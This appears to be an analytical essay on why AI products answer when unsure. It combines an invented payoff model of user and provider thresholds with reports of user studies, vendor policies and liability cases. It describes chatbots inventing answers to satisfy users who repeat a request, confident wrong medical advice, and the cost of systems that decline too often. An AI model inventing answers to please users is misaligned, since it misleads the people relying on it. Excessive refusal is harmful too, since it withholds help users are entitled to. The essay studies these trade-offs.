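The payoffs in this illustration are invented. The user gains 1 point from a right answer, loses 3 from a wrong one and gets 0 if the system declines, so the user wants an answer only above 0.75. The provider gains 1 for any answer the user accepts, right or wrong. It loses 3 for an error the user notices, and 0.5 for declining, since a disappointed user may go elsewhere. If users notice a share v of the errors, an answer with probability p of being right earns the provider, on average,

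p + (1 − p) × [(1 − v) − 3v] = 1 − 4v(1 − p).

Declining earns −0.5, so the provider should answer when

p > 1 − 0.375/v.

If users notice every error, the provider's threshold is 0.625, which is below the user's 0.75 only because the provider loses points by declining. If users notice one error in five, the right-hand side is negative and the provider should always answer. Even an answer that is certain to be wrong then earns the provider 0.2 points on average, while declining loses it 0.5.

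The table applies these thresholds to the ten questions of the running example, treating the confidences as true probabilities.

| Who sets the threshold | Threshold | Questions answered | User's expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0.75 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Provider, all errors noticed | 0.625 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Provider, three in four noticed | 0.5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Provider, half noticed | 0.25 | 9 | −3.0 |
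| Provider, one in five noticed | None | 10 | −5.2 |

The provider's choice does users little harm as long as they notice most errors. Once they notice 37.5% or fewer, the provider has no reason to decline any question. The size of the conflict in a real product therefore depends on what share of errors its users notice and how much they resent a non-answer.

### What users and raters reward

Many products collect ratings. Slack's assistant Slackbot, for example, has a thumbs-down button for reporting invented replies. But a rating can only reflect errors the user noticed, and the same limit applies to the human comparisons developers use in training.

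Suppose a rater compares an answer with "I don't know" and prefers the answer unless they notice an error in it. If the answer is correct with probability p, and raters notice the error in a wrong answer with probability v, the answer wins with probability 1 − v(1 − p). When v is below one half, the answer wins most comparisons even if it is almost certainly wrong, and a model trained on those comparisons learns to answer. Developers can raise v by hiring experts and giving them time to check, which costs more than asking for a quick preference.

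Several studies suggest that people's trust in an answer depends partly on how it is written. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) describes a Purdue University study of 517 programming questions. ChatGPT's replies contained misinformation 52% of the time, but people tended to trust them because they were polite and well written. That error rate is long out of date, but style may still affect trust. McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026) reports that Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted chatbots more when they were more conversational, even when the information was "ridiculously wrong". The researchers think that giving users a way to verify replies may restore some scepticism.

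An earlier experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024), tested what happens when the system admits doubt, which neither of these studies did. In it, 404 people answered medical questions with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, but their own answers became more accurate. This is the conflict in the illustration between helping users and keeping their good opinion of the product. However, the system still gave an answer each time, and the experiment did not measure whether people would return to it.

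### The experiments on "I don't know"

It is harder to establish how many errors users notice. The most direct recent evidence comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model the researchers chose because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

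In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had recorded in advance. This time the rates were 44% and 3%.

The later experiments added payments in some conditions, where people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and earned nothing for declining. This amounts to an error penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. The table gives the results for the people who played for money. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares.

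| Experiment | Advice | Declined | Right | Wrong | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | None | 21% | 33% | 46% | −0.13 |
| Study 2 | On request | 2% | 17% | 81% | −0.64 |
| Study 3 | None | 41% | 27% | 32% | −0.05 |
| Study 3 | On request | 8% | 16% | 76% | −0.60 |
| Study 4 | None | 39% | 27% | 34% | −0.07 |
| Study 4 | Shown automatically | 7% | 14% | 79% | −0.65 |

Every group would have done better by declining every question. The groups without advice nearly broke even, while those with advice lost about six cents a question.

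Advice also made people more confident. In Study 2, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 rose from 29.6 to 75.9 when no money was at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when it was. When no money was at stake, people without advice got 27.5% of their replies right and people with advice got 9.2% right, so the advice must have led some people to give up right answers for wrong ones.

Money raised the rate of declining slightly in most comparisons, by similar amounts with and without the model's advice. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to the model would weaken this effect. Money also made people consult the model less. In Study 3, they asked for its advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions when they could lose money, and 5.27 when they could not.

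These results suggest that users may catch only a small share of errors when an answer is plausible and they know little about the subject. In the illustration, the provider should always answer under those conditions. But the questions were deliberately extreme, and people may decline more when they know the subject or have seen the assistant make mistakes. The effect of an assistant that is usually right is also untested.

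The experiments measured people's own willingness to say "I don't know", not their demand for a product that says it. The model never declined to answer in the recorded replies, and participants could not choose between a cautious assistant and a bold one or come back the next day. They made fewer requests when money was at stake, which may be because people value reliability more when errors cost them money. They may also have just taken more care over their own answers.

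### Competition, and Xing's prediction

When users compare two products, they see the questions each one declines but only some of its errors, so the product that makes more errors can appear to fail less often. In the running example, suppose users notice one error in five. A product that answers all ten questions makes four errors, of which users notice 0.8 on average. With a threshold of 0.55, it makes one error and declines four questions, so users see an average of 4.2 failures.

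OpenAI described penalising confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty as a "straightforward fix". Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, replied that AI companies have no economic incentive to make this change, Tangermann reports in *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*. Xing argued that frequent "I don't know" replies would drive users away and that estimating confidence would make each reply more expensive to produce.

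The first part of the argument depends on how often a product would have to decline in ordinary use, and benchmark results are a poor guide to that. GPT-5-mini declined more than half of the SimpleQA questions, but those questions were chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models. A product would decline far less often when asked for help with an email or a well-known fact. A penalty for errors also doesn't commit a company to a strict threshold. A penalty of 0.25 gives a threshold of 0.2, so the product would withhold only answers with less than an estimated 20% chance of being correct.

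OpenAI has also released models that often decline to answer, including GPT-5-mini and GPT-6 Astra, as has Google with Gemini 4 Argon. Commercial pressure did not prevent these releases, which counts against a strong reading of Xing's claim. The releases are weaker evidence about consumer products, because a company can change the instructions or add a search tool before a model reaches the public. NewsGuard's audits found that finished products, by contrast, stopped declining to answer altogether between August 2024 and August 2025.

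Xing's point about cost applies more to some methods than others. Asking for two replies and comparing them at least doubles the computation, and the selective-generation method that Joren and colleagues tested on open models sampled 20 answers to each question. That is a serious expense for a product with millions of users. But the model already computes token probabilities as it writes an answer, and stating its confidence adds only a few words. These cheaper scores often rank answers less well, so a company may have to choose between paying for a better signal and declining more questions that the model would have answered correctly.

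Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, says in an article in IBM's online magazine, IBM Think, that a model that replies "I don't know" to everything is not very useful. She wants rewards and evaluations that help developers choose a point between that extreme and constant guessing. Her answer to Xing is more modest than claiming that users will welcome non-answers, and it is easier to defend.

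### What providers publish

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks declining to answer below a right answer and above a wrong one. Any error penalty above zero satisfies this ranking. A penalty of 0.01 implies a threshold of about 1%, and a penalty of 99 implies a threshold of 99%, so two products could follow the same ranking and behave quite differently. The *Model Spec* also describes some of its rules as defaults that developers or users can override, because they will not suit every user and context.

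Google says it shows AI Overviews, the written summaries above some of its search results, when they can add something to an ordinary search and when it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". It tries to keep them off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and they may not appear for breaking news, where accuracy depends on the latest information. Google also discusses "data voids", subjects on which the web has little reliable material.

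These rules withhold answers for several reasons. Keeping Overviews off dangerous topics is a policy refusal, while leaving them out of breaking news is closer to abstention, but decided by subject instead of by individual answer. A subject-level rule is simple to apply and needs no confidence score, but it also withholds the easy answers within a difficult subject.

Google's *AI features and your website*, written for website owners, adds that Overviews often don't appear because the system shows them only when they add to the ordinary results. Google can decline to answer more easily than a chatbot company can, because a user who gets no Overview still gets a page of links. Declining may therefore do Google almost no harm. In the illustration, removing the penalty for declining raises the provider's threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 when users notice half of the errors. When users notice one in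 five, removing the penalty makes no difference, and the provider should still always answer.

Engagement also affects coverage. According to Robby Stein, vice president of product at Google Search, Google tracks whether people interact with AI Overviews and, if they don't, gradually stops showing them for similar searches. Search Engine Land covered the CNN interview in which he discussed this. *AI Overviews Appear Less Often When Searchers Ignore Them, Google Confirms*, an article by Stan Ventures, which sells search-marketing services, reports his account in more detail.

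This rule sets a threshold on users' interest, which may have little to do with the chance that a summary is right. People might ignore a correct summary because they wanted to visit a particular website, or click on a false one because it is surprising. If engagement falls when users recognise bad summaries, the rule will remove some errors, but not those that users find convincing.

Slack warns customers that if Slackbot replies "I don't know" and the user asks it to try again without new instructions, it is likely to hallucinate an answer to satisfy them. Under Chow's rule, a repeated request is not a reason to answer, because it adds no evidence and p stays the same. At most, the request may mean that the user would accept a guess, in which case the system should label the reply as one.

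Slack advises users to name a specific channel or person for Slackbot to consult, which can raise p. It also suggests asking the same question in a new chat to see whether the replies agree. This is the answer-twice check that Kalai and colleagues tested, except that here the user runs it.

These statements describe principles and warnings. Companies mostly don't publish their thresholds, how often ordinary users receive a non-answer, or what those users do next. Without such data, outsiders can't test Xing's prediction or determine how much of a product's coverage is due to commercial pressure.

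### Liability, business customers and high stakes

A provider may become more cautious if it has to pay for errors that the user never notices. In *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, Willison quotes Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on a German ruling that held Google liable for errors in its AI Overviews. They argue that a company is liable when human writers it hires get a summary wrong, and that treating AI summaries differently would reward companies for replacing people.

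In the illustration, liability adds an average cost of k points to every error, whether or not the user notices it. The provider's threshold becomes

1 − 1.5 / (4v + k).

If users notice one error in five, k must exceed 0.7 before the provider has any reason to decline, and it must reach 5.2 before the provider wants the same threshold as the user. One lawsuit over a rare error might therefore change little. A false statement about a named business is also more likely to end up in court than a wrong date, so a cautious company might withhold answers on whole subjects where it expects legal claims, without changing its threshold elsewhere.

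Businesses that offer a chatbot to their own customers have another reason to care about wrong replies, because they may have to deal with the resulting complaints, refunds and lost trust. They can write requirements into a contract, but they too depend on someone noticing the errors. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, point out that researchers often conflate scepticism about a reply, checking it against another source, and relying on it in a decision. Someone can doubt a reply and still act on it without checking. If the reply is wrong, a business that counts complaints will miss the error, and one that measures only scepticism may expect more checking than takes place.

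High stakes raise the user's threshold, but not necessarily the provider's. In the *BMJ Open* study of medical questions that LBC reported, 58% of Grok's replies were problematic, as were 52% of ChatGPT's and 50% of Meta AI's. When questions were designed to draw out bad advice, the chatbots answered without adequate caveats. This is evidence that a medical subject alone was not enough to make general consumer chatbots cautious, though the results may not apply to systems that companies build for hospitals.

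### The cost of declining too often

Commercial pressure to answer also protects users from a system that declines too often. For the user in the illustration, a threshold of 0.9 would leave only one of the ten questions answered and reduce the expected score from 2.0 points to 0.8, while a threshold of 0.5 would reduce it only to 1.2. Too much caution can therefore do more harm than too little, even for someone who loses three times as much from an error as they gain from a right answer.

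Declining scores zero in these calculations, but a user who receives no answer still has a question. They may find a better source, give up, or ask another chatbot that guesses. If that chatbot always answers and is equally likely to be right, the user ends up with as many errors as if the first had answered, and has wasted time. In the film experiments, more than half of the answers people gave without advice were wrong, even when errors cost them money. An assistant that declined those questions would not have stopped people from guessing.

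Commercial pressure is an unreliable way to correct over-abstention because users notice every non-answer but can't tell whether the withheld answer was right. Their complaints therefore push a provider to answer more questions, both those the system would get right and those it would get wrong. To respond well, the provider has to estimate what share of the withheld answers were right, for instance by having people grade a sample. If that share is well below the threshold, the complaints are a consequence of keeping the system reliable, but if it is above, the system is abstaining too often.

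### Alternatives to a bare "I don't know"

When a model declines to answer, the provider can reduce what the user loses by offering something else useful. If a reply contains several claims, the provider can keep those above the threshold and remove the rest. Slack does a limited version of this by replacing links, channels or people that it detects Slackbot has invented with a tag such as "Link not found". The check is reliable because the software only has to look for the item in the customer's workspace. The rest of the reply may still be wrong, so Slack tells users to review all of it when they see a tag.

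A system can remove doubtful content, in which case users may not realise that something is missing, or leave it in and mark it. *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer's study of user trust, treats these as separate design choices because marking a claim as doubtful reveals that the system produced it. Highlighting leaves the decision to users, but it works only if they pay attention to the marks. Hiding doesn't depend on users' attention, but it also withholds some correct claims.

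Stating uncertainty helps users who can act on it. A programmer may welcome an answer that is 40% likely to be right, because they can test it by running the code. A patient deciding whether to take a drug has no such test, and may remember the answer but forget the doubt. The wording also matters commercially if, as Kim and colleagues found, admitting doubt lowers confidence in the whole system.

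An answer engine can give links without a composed answer, as Google does when no Overview appears. This is most useful when the search has found relevant pages that conflict or don't fully settle the question. The user then has to read the pages, and may find the same false story that would have misled the system. If the question is missing a detail, asking for it is usually better than any of these options, because the user's reply can raise p.

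Finally, the provider could let users choose how strict the system should be. Someone looking for ideas might choose a threshold of 0.5 and a hospital 0.9. Current models respond poorly to thresholds stated in the prompt, so software would probably have to apply the setting to a calibrated confidence score. The provider would still choose the default, which would apply to everyone who never changes the setting.
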